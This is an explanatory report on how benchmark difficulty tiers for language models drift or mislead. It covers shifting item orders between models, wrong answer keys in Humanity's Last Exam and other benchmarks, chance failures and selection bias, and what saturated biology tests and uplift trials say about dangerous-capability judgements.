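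The 12 models did rank the four types of question in much the same order of difficulty, with an agreement of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of steps failed to capture this order. Numerical reasoning was the hardest type on average, at 67.2%. The one non-specialist who tried 60 of the questions also did worst on it, with 9 of 16 correct.

Human labels seem to work better when they record whether people actually solved an item. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a downloadable model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct judgment, 25.5% of those with one, 36.8% with two and 46.8% with three. Accuracy generally rose for the other models too, though less clearly for small ones. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong,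 so human failure no longer meant that a puzzle was difficult for this model.

Agreement in other studies is only moderate. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models across 19 combinations of task and language and found an average rank correlation of 0.52, with individual models ranging from 0.30 to 0.57. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that involve finding words that fit spelling rules. More than 83% of people found "loll", but the models missed it 98.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.457) more than any of them agreed with people. The paper cautions that it measured the two kinds of agreement differently. Still, the result suggests that models have their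 own order of difficulty, and that other models' results predict it better than people's results do.

### When the order should break

The order of two items changes when a new model improves much more on one than on the other. Suppose item A is harder than item B, with difficulties $b_A$ and $b_B$ in logits, and a new model gains $g_A$ logits on items like A and $g_B$ on items like B. Then A becomes the easier item if

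$$g_A - g_B > b_A - b_B.$$

For example, suppose an old model passes 30% of long calculations and 60% of questions about subtle wording, a gap of 1.25 logits. Its successor can run code, which adds 3 logits on the calculations, and reads better, which adds 0.5 logits on the wording questions. The successor will pass about 90% of the calculations and 71% of the wording questions, so the order of difficulty reverses.

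This condition explains why widely spaced tiers are safer than closely spaced ones. At the target scores of 75%, 50% and 25%, neighbouring tiers in NOLLI are 1.1 logits apart. To reverse Easy and Medium, a new training method would have to multiply the odds of success on Medium puzzles by more than three times the factor for Easy ones. Reversing Easy and Hard would take more than nine times the factor. Either reversal is unlikely if the tiers need the same skills in different amounts, but much more likely if the harder tier needs a skill that the easier one does not.

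One of the Korean tasks, called Time, is an example of the second case. The answers are dates, and some puzzles require the traditional Korean cycle of 60 named days. These puzzles make up 34% of the Easy tier, 60% of the Medium tier and 91% of the Hard tier. Gemini 3 Flash scored 54% on Medium and 19% on Hard, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% and 93%. The two tiers were almost equally hard for the larger model, apparently because it could work out the cycle.

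The order is even less stable between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same on the English and Korean ciphers, averaging 51.0% and 54.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 74.3% on the English ciphers and 5.7% on the Korean ones. With a gap that large, it must have done better on Hard English ciphers than on Easy Korean ones. A catalogue that pooled the two tasks and ranked ciphers only by tier name would put those two tiers in the wrong order for this model.

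Choi and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of the Korean ciphers to splitting syllable blocks into letters. Korean writing groups letters into these blocks, so a model has to take them apart, shift the letters and rebuild the blocks. When the letters were already separated and only had to be shifted, the 12 models averaged 97.9%. When the models also had to take the blocks apart, the average fell to 26.7%. A tool that split and rebuilt syllables would probably make these puzzles much easier and leave Sudoku as hard as before.

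Training can have uneven effects even within a benchmark. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one of their ten difficulty groups at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were smaller on groups whose difficulty was further from that of the training group. On BIG-Bench Hard, training Qwen2.5 14B on the hardest groups made it worse at easy questions. Training only on hard items narrows the gap between hard and easy items and could eventually reverse their order. However, the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and developers of leading models train on mixtures of easy and hard material, which should produce more even gains.

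New models may also fail on different items from other models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of commonsense questions with misleading cues, compared which items 12 models failed. The five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker downloadable models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. If that is typical, a difficulty order based on weak models will carry over well to other weak models and less well to some of the strongest ones.

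### Subjects and regions in civil service exams

Comparing whole groups of models makes the effect of ability on order easier to see. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on more than 8,000 civil service exam questions in 17 subjects from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. Each question is a scanned image in its original language. Judging by average scores, the relative difficulty of many subjects was largely the same for the top five models, a middle seven and a bottom eleven. Top models often scored above 90% in philosophy and psychology, while earth science, geography and law were among the hardest subjects for all three groups.

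Averages over several models can hide disagreement between them. In *RealMath*, machine learning was o3's worst subject on questions from mathematics papers and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's two best. But o3 was relatively good at machine learning questions from computer science papers. Machine learning questions made up only about 3% of one large batch of the mathematics set, so the difference between the two models may be chance. The civil service exams have far more questions per region, and the order of difficulty does change between models there.

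| Accuracy | Japan | India | South Korea | EU | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 35% | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 68.4% | 91.2% | 83.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6% | 69.2% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 66.5% | 74.4% | 89.0% | 96.1% |

Taiwan's questions are the easiest for every model, but the hardest region varies. Japan's questions are the hardest on average, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 20 points higher on them than on India's. Tiers based on the average score would therefore put Japan and India in the wrong order for these two models. Kim and colleagues attribute the low Japanese scores to vertical text, mixed scripts and small pronunciation marks. For models that can read such pages, only the difficulty of the questions themselves remains.

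Gemini 3 Pro reversed the order again. It scored 56 points lower than its predecessor on the Japanese questions, but slightly higher on those from Taiwan and the EU. It may have been worse at reading Japanese exam pages. But the marking rules counted missing or wrongly formatted answers as errors, so such answers could also explain the drop. Until someone checks the model's answers, the drop is weak evidence that the Japanese questions became harder than the Indian ones for newer models.

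## Whether the hardest items are hard, faulty or mismeasured

Models can fail items for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as Gemini 3 Pro may have done on the Japanese exams. The answer key may be wrong, or the model may have had bad luck on an item it usually passes. A tier based on failures mixes these items with the hard ones.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of which have wrong answer keys, and the best model solves 90% of the other 970. The model fails 97 sound items. It is also marked wrong on the 30 faulty ones, assuming its answers never match the wrong keys. If every failed item goes into the difficult tier, 30 of the tier's 127 items are faulty, or 24%, compared with 3% of the whole benchmark.

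This share grows as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound items and just as many of the faulty ones.

| Score on the 970 sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of the difficult tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

In general, if $f$ is the share of items with wrong keys and $p$ is the model's score on the sound ones, the faulty share of the failed items is

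$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)}.$$

Reassigning an old benchmark's difficulty tiers with a newer model makes the difficult tier smaller and raises its share of errors. Filtering a new benchmark, as MMLU-Pro did, can concentrate errors in the same way unless someone also corrects the answer keys.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, keeping only those that leading models had failed. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If a hypothetical 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of those, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions (27%) would have been faulty when they reached human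 reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the benchmark's creators did not expect them to check every solution in full.

In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). As Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, independent experts and an agent that searches scientific papers checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller, vetted set of questions.

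The makers replied with lower figures. Before release, they had recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full and settle any disputes with the organisers and question writers. The expert disagreement rate was 15.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 20%). A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's result. The makers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

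Both estimates are likely to be biased. FutureHouse's figure may be too high, because an answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right. The makers let question writers defend their own questions, which could make their figure too low, since writers of accepted questions received co-authorship and sometimes a prize of $500 or $5,000. Even 15.4% is five times the error rate in the invented example.

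### What happened when experts corrected the keys

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as they stood, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. In one medical question, the answer key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (a paralysis of eye muscles) in the reticular formation, and the experts changed it to the midbrain. Some corrections changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows four models' results on the text-only questions. Its "corrected items" are those whose question or answer changed.

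| Model | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after | All items, before | All items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

For most models, scores rose about a quarter as much across all items as on the corrected ones. If scores on the other items stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had their question or answer changed. That share is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the makers', although some of the changes only fixed notation.

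The corrected items don't seem to have been unusually hard. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them and, judging from the table, about 40% on the rest. But the rest include the uncertain items, and any wrong answer keys among those would lower the score. The corrections may also favour models slightly, because Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest and check repairs, though experts made the final decisions.

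The corrections didn't change the order of the seven models in the main results, apart from breaking a tie. With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, the top score was in the medium tier before and after the corrections. The same eight-point gain would have moved a benchmark with a top score of 25% from difficult to medium.

Faulty items also lower the highest score a benchmark allows. If a perfect model were marked wrong on 15.4% of the questions, it would score about 85%, and a top score of 80% would leave about 5 points of headroom instead of 20. HLE's makers plan to move researchers to a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, once leading models approach this "noise ceiling".

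### Reviewing the items that models fail

Checking every answer key in a large benchmark takes a lot of work, but reviewers can start with the items the model failed. In the invented example, the model failed 127 items, about an eighth of the benchmark, and experts would find all 30 faulty items by reviewing only those.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They ran several leading models on questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys, removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, and called the revised benchmarks "platinum benchmarks". In one of the contradictory questions, a farmer had ten cattle stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next.

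| Benchmark | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after | Share of errors due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

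A model's last few failures on an easy benchmark may not all be errors in the key. In these results, most are on HotpotQA, but not on Winograd. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" refers to. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues also found that several models, when asked for the second of two events, named the first more than 85% of the time. Such items are sound and easy for people, but they belong in a difficult tier if the tier is meant to describe those models.

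However, reviewing only failures misses items where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds. The method also biases corrected scores upward, because correcting the key of an item that a model failed can only raise the model's score, while the errors that would lower it are among the items the model passed. Reviewers could estimate this bias by also checking a random sample of passed items.

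Expert review is least reliable on the hardest items. The experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam disagreed, and more than a quarter of the questions remained uncertain in the later revision. A cataloguer who leaves uncertain items in the difficult tier is probably keeping some faulty ones, but removing them all would probably also discard some of the hardest items that are sound.

### Using many models to find faulty items

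When an item's answer key is wrong, stronger models are often less likely than weaker ones to match it, because they give the right answer more often. The reverse is true on sound items, so comparing the results of many models can often reveal a wrong key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measured this with the four-parameter model, in which each item has a ceiling $d$ on its pass rate. They fitted each item's curve twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0. A ceiling of 1 makes success more likely as ability rises, and a ceiling of 0 makes it less likely. Their score for each item is

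$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better. Suppose the five weaker of ten models match the key and the five stronger ones don't. The falling curve can fit these results almost perfectly, while the rising curve can do no better than a flat 50%, so the score is about 0.69.

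They applied the method to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using results from 114 models. Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong answer keys. In one benchmark, which tests whether models can pick the better of two answers, the answer marked as better for a question about Japanese business etiquette included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A much simpler method was right 91.5% of the time. It ranks items by how often the ten best models' answers differ from the key.

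Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to identify the wrong keys, so these precision figures depend on its accuracy. If strong models make the same mistake on an item, GPT-5.4 may make it too. The method also needs many models to be precise. Among the 100 highest-scoring items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. The pools that set tiers usually have 15 models or fewer.

The score works poorly on the items that most need checking. If every model fails an item, both curves can lie almost flat near zero, and the score can't separate a very hard item from a faulty one. The models' answers may help, because models that all give the same answer may be right even if the key marks it wrong, while models that give many different answers are more likely to be guessing. But strong models can also agree on a tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a faulty key.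 Land and Bikel therefore use a high score as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

A model's low stated confidence can be another sign that a question is flawed. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with flawed wording, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. But low confidence alone is weak evidence of a flaw, since a model should also be unsure about a sound question that is too hard for it.

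A model can also do suspiciously well on faulty items. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge other models' answers, matched 78% of the keys the audit had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public. Either way, a faulty item could leave the difficult tier uncorrected.

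### Items failed by chance

Even if every answer key is right, a single attempt doesn't reliably measure an item's difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 500 easier items and a 10% chance of passing each of 500 harder ones, and that its attempts are independent. On one attempt, it fails about 50 of the easier items and 450 of the harder ones. These 500 failures become the difficult tier, on which the model has scored 0% by definition. On a second attempt, it passes about 45 of the 50 easier items and 45 of the 450 harder ones, so the same model now scores about 18% on the tier.

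Giving the model five attempts at each item solves most of this problem if the cataloguer counts an item as difficult when the model passes it at most twice. The tier then contains about 496 of the harder items and 4 of the easier ones. The model's expected score on a sixth attempt at these items is 10.7%, close to its true pass rate of 10% on the harder items. Requiring the model to fail all five times would work less well, since the tier would keep only about 295 of the harder items.

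Real items have pass rates ranging from 0% to 100%, and those near a cut-off need many more attempts to classify reliably. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with a small language model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They called a problem difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then measured the overlap between the difficult sets from two separate evaluations of the same model, dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one.

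With 8 attempts per problem, the predicted agreement was 0.63. If the two sets are the same size, about 23% of the problems in each are missing from the other. Agreement rose to 0.73 with 16 attempts and 0.88 with 128. Chakma and colleagues projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts and reaching 0.95 would take 2,111. They advise against relying on these two projections without further measurement. However, they had tested the method by predicting agreement at 40 and 64 attempts before running them, and both results fell within the predicted ranges.

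Problems near the cut-off cause most of the disagreement. With 8 attempts, a problem counts as difficult only if the model never solves it. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% is left out of the difficult set 34% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 20% is included 17% of the time. With 128 attempts, both errors are rare. Running that many attempts on every item is impractical for most benchmarks, but a cataloguer could start with a few attempts per item and add more only for items whose confidence intervals include the cut-off.

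The results also depend on how the attempts are combined. Pooling 128 attempts into one pass rate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four batches of 32 and requiring a problem to be difficult in every batch gave 0.79. In another comparison, Chakma and colleagues applied a published rule for finding "unlearnable" problems to five training runs. The rule selected 74 problems, a looser version selected 228, and each run alone gave between 145 and 150.

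The "unlearnable" label still had some value for the group as a whole. Problems that earlier researchers had given that label improved during training at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. An unstable set can therefore support claims about the average difficult item better than claims about any particular item. The exact numbers come from one small model and one dataset, and would change with the share of items near the cut-off.

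### Separate models for selecting and reporting

Chance failures also distort comparisons between models if only some of them were used to select the items. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question with a short exact answer only if every model in the filter failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model passed. The filter models still scored above zero on the finished benchmark, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1. Humanity's Last Exam attributes these scores to random variation in the models' answers, and warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

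Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was used to filter the questions, scored 4.1%. The later Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used, scored 7.8%. Some of that gain may come from the filtering. The benchmark's makers could avoid this bias by selecting questions with one group of models and reporting scores only for others. But unless they selected questions with older models, they couldn't report scores for the models people most want to compare.

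Models that weren't used to select the items may still share the selecting models' weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 was not in the filter and scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, which suggests that these were not merely questions the filter models happened to get wrong. But neither separate models nor repeated attempts can reveal a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time, whether or not it was in the filter.

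### The best score of ten equal models

Luck also affects the tier of a whole benchmark, because the top score is a maximum. Suppose ten models each have a true score of 68% and take a test of 100 items. Each measured score has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the models' results are independent, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which gives an expected top score of

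$$68 + 1.54 \times 4.7 \approx 75\%.$$

The chance that at least one model scores above 70% is about 97%, so the threshold rule will almost certainly classify the benchmark as easy, although every model's true score puts it in the medium tier. With 100 such models, the expected top score is about 80%.

The independence assumption is too strong, since models tend to fail the same items. If every pair of models has a correlation of $r$ across items, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. After Land and Bikel removed near-duplicates from their panel, the most similar remaining pair had a correlation of 0.78. If all ten models were that similar, the expected top score would be about 71%, still just above the cut-off. Correlation doesn't make the top score reliable, though, because a lucky selection of items would then raise most of the scores together.

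A cataloguer can guard against false precision by printing an interval next to the top score and not assigning a tier when the interval includes a cut-off. For a score of 75% on 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 83%, so the benchmark could be medium or easy. At a score of 70%, a margin of two points either side requires about 2,000 items. But an ordinary interval is centred on the inflated top score, so it doesn't correct for having picked the luckiest model.

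Retesting the winner on the same items removes the luck in its answers but not the luck in which items the test contains. Testing it on new items removes both. The maker could instead choose the best model on one half of the benchmark and report its score on the other half. In the example, this would bring the expected score back to 68%, but the standard error would rise from 4.7 points to 6.6 because the reported score would rest on only 50 items.

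## What an outdated tier means when dangerous capabilities are judged

A developer's safety team or a regulator has to decide whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm. That depends on what people can do with the model, so a label such as "difficult for the models of 2024" doesn't settle it. The label has to refer to something outside the models, such as experts' scores or what beginners achieve with a model's help. A tier based on recent models' scores is good enough for finding a test that shows which of two models is better.

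Biology tests show how much the two kinds of label can differ. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, which its makers developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, the test would still count as difficult if the best model scored 25%, but that model would have beaten the average expert, so a reader would be seriously mistaken to find the label reassuring.

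Updating the tier would not solve this problem. If the best model reached 75%, the test would be relabeled as easy, and a reader might conclude that it covers trivial knowledge, even though the questions would be as hard for people as before.

### Scores that overtook the experts

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only part of the VCT, the top score more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other tests, including the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

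Scores on three of the benchmarks, including the WMDP biology questions, levelled off well below 100%. Justen thinks this suggests saturation and errors in the benchmarks. Such errors are particularly risky in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a reader could mistake the missing points for a gap in the model's knowledge.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a later report from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to tests of biological knowledge that could be used for good or harm. They found that many tasks no longer helped to tell models apart, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks.

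A total score can hide such gains. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks that every recent model passes and 20 difficult ones. If a new model passes ten of the difficult tasks and its predecessor passed two, the total rises from 82% to 90%. The benchmark is in the easy tier both times, even though the new model passes five times as many difficult tasks.

Part of RAND's finding is unsurprising, because once models pass the easy tasks, they can improve only on the difficult ones. The important claim is that the difficult tasks are relevant to real risks. Item response theory can't establish that, so people who understand the threat have to judge which tasks matter.

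### Two readings of a test that became easy

When models begin to pass a difficult test of dangerous capabilities, they may have become more dangerous, or the test may never have measured the danger. Ho and Berg (2025) considered both possibilities in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers for Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, all but the VCT were largely saturated by June 2025.

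In favour of the first reading, Ho and Berg think that models' success on the VCT, which targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online, lends some credibility to the claim that the models could help amateurs. In favour of the second, they note that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. Another test asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

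They conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous then depends on how often harmless models pass too.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
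|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the first two rows, a fail is reassuring because it lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. A pass is alarming in the first row but only mildly worrying in the second. In the last row, the result is uninformative because harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones. People who disagree about a saturated danger test mostly disagree about which row applies, and they can't determine that from the scores alone.

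Sceptics prefer the second reading for two main reasons. Laboratory work requires physical skill learned by practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests barely cover either. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but doubt that they rule out the danger, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles.

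Ho and Berg concluded that developers may need to take precautions before the question is settled. Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Ho and Berg found this largely justified, although they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make them.

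### What people achieve with a model's help

Uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model, are the most likely to distinguish between the two readings. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly argues that danger tests should assess how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, not just whether it can do a task.

Two trials published in February 2026 gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts.

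Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

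Together, the trials support the second reading for mid-2025 models. Novices could use models to get good answers on a screen, but the models did not clearly help them finish the work in a laboratory. The trials also differed in other ways, so the physical work may not explain the whole gap.

The laboratory trial doesn't show that models made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models more than doubling the rate or cutting it to about a quarter. People with models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They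 chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The result also applies only to the models that people used in the summer of 2025. The trial ended in August and the paper appeared the following February, by which time developers had released stronger models. An uplift result therefore needs a date as much as a difficulty tier does. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies regularly, for instance every six months. Repeated trials would test the two readings better than any single trial. The benchmarks probably measure something relevant to the danger if novices' success in the laboratory rises along with benchmark scores, and probably don't if only the scores rise.

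Even a good trial can overstate or understate the danger. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might not have. But an attacker might also be more determined than the participants and take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### What evaluators should disclose

Until there are more trials, most readers have to rely on the scores that developers publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, after consulting 23 experts. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet all of them and still have a poor test or a dangerous model.

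For full credit under STREAM, a developer must state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability, because science undergraduates score 60%. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence for it and calls for further testing. Ho and Berg describe the same asymmetry. A separate criterion requires developers to say what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model passes a test could decide afterwards that the test was too easy to matter.

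For human baselines, STREAM asks developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how much time they had and what resources they could use. These details affect the label, because rushed or poorly motivated experts will score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer may leave out the human baseline if it explains why. One acceptable reason is that weaker models already score far above experts, so the comparison no longer helps. The developer then needs another reference point, such as score ranges that a panel of experts agrees are worrying. This may become the usual case. Cai (2025), who works on AI biology tests at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many of these tests were "pretty much saturated" and that the next generation would have to go beyond human experts.

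Comparing a model only with other models carries a risk that McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". For example, developers might treat a model as safe if it scores below the current leader on a virology test. When the leader scores 30%, a model scoring 50% would prompt an investigation. Once the leader reaches 60%, the same model would pass, although its score is still more than twice the experts' average. A tier set by the top score shifts in the same way each time it is renewed. This is harmless when ranking models, but not when judging danger.

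Early reports fell well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and the Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23.

### A passed test in a 2026 system card

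A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks at release. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls a VCT score "notable" if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic does not describe the test as saturated when reporting this result, and cut-offs at 30% and 70% would place the test in the medium tier.

Anthropic's threshold has the advantage of coming from people and not moving when models improve, but models passed it long ago. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.574 for that model and 0.483 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Once a series of models has passed a threshold, a safety team can no longer use it to tell whether the latest one is more dangerous.

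The test also seems unable to separate its leading models, even though their scores are far from 100%. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. The models may have reached a ceiling set by faulty items, or they may all lack the same knowledge.

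Anthropic plans to drop another automated test, which is still difficult by its scores, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic increasingly doubts whether the results are meaningful proxies for real-world success, because the marking may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. Here the second reading applies to a test that models still fail. A low score is also less reassuring as a result, because a model could fail such a test and still be dangerous.

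Anthropic concludes from its wider set of evaluations that Mythos 5.1 may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applies safeguards as if the model can. Anthropic relies heavily on human judgement for the more serious question of whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, and none gave it a 4. These ratings compare the model with human experts rather than with other models, but they come from small panels whose members can disagree widely. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

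Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly later model, reports that its results "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1. Relying on that comparison alone would risk ratcheting, since many modest differences can add up to a large one. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. That is a better basis for the decision, because a later model that overcame those weaknesses would fail the check even if it differed little from its predecessor.
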